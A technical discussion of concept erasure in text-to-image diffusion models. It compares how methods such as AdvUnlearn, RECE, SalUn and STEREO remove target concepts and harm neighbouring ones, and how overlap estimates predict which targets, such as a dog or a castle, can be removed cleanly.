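| Method | Direct prompts that no longer give the target | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
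| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |

AdvUnlearn did almost no harm to controls, but neighbours lost more than a quarter of their accuracy. The paper also subtracts neighbour preservation from control preservation to get a "damage gap", which is 27.9 points for AdvUnlearn. The gap shows whether the damage is concentrated on neighbours, but it can't replace the two scores, because a method that destroyed every picture would have a gap of zero.

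The paper recommends choosing test neighbours by the overlap of their activations, which is a reasonable start but could miss paired concepts such as lock and key. When Amara and colleagues erased the concept of a goat, different methods harmed different animals, so a fixed list of neighbours may favour one method over another.

Two measures of how well an edit preserves a neighbouring concept can disagree, so an editor who checks only one can miss a possible problem. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy with CARE, SpongeBob's FID was lower than with AdaVD (7.4 against 8.6), which suggests better preservation. But his CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7 with CARE, while AdaVD left it unchanged. The low CLIP score may be an error, because SpongeBob scored 27.2 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey.

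### A dog and a castle

Before changing a model, an editor can estimate κ, the overlap between a target's activations and those of other concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* proposes using such estimates to predict which targets can be removed cleanly. Its procedure takes 700 pictures per target. Among the paper's five main targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the dog had the highest estimate (0.89) and the castle the lowest (0.27).

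STEREO allows a fair comparison because it stopped every direct prompt from producing either target. As the estimates predicted, it harmed the dog's neighbours more than the castle's. But the castle's neighbours still lost two thirds of their accuracy, despite its "low overlap". ESD, by contrast, harmed the castle's neighbours more.

The five concepts that produce the dog's high estimate are all dogs themselves. If the aim is to remove all dogs, these belong with the targets, and wolves, foxes and cats would make better neighbours. The editor should then estimate κ again with the new list. The overlap would probably be smaller, but it might not disappear. The horse, for example, would still have an estimate of at least 0.41 without any horses on its list, because of donkeys alone.

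If the aim is to remove the word "dog" but keep the breeds, the high estimate is a reason to start with a mild edit and strengthen it gradually. At each strength, the editor would test four sets of prompts: those that name a dog, those that only imply one, those for the breeds and those for unrelated objects. The paper uses about 200 pictures for each set. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error is then nearly three percentage points, so small differences between two edits may be due to chance.

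The castle needs the same tests, with fortresses and palaces as neighbours. Its low estimate also applies only to the model and settings that produced it. In SD-XL, the castle's estimate is 0.72, so it no longer looks easy to edit.
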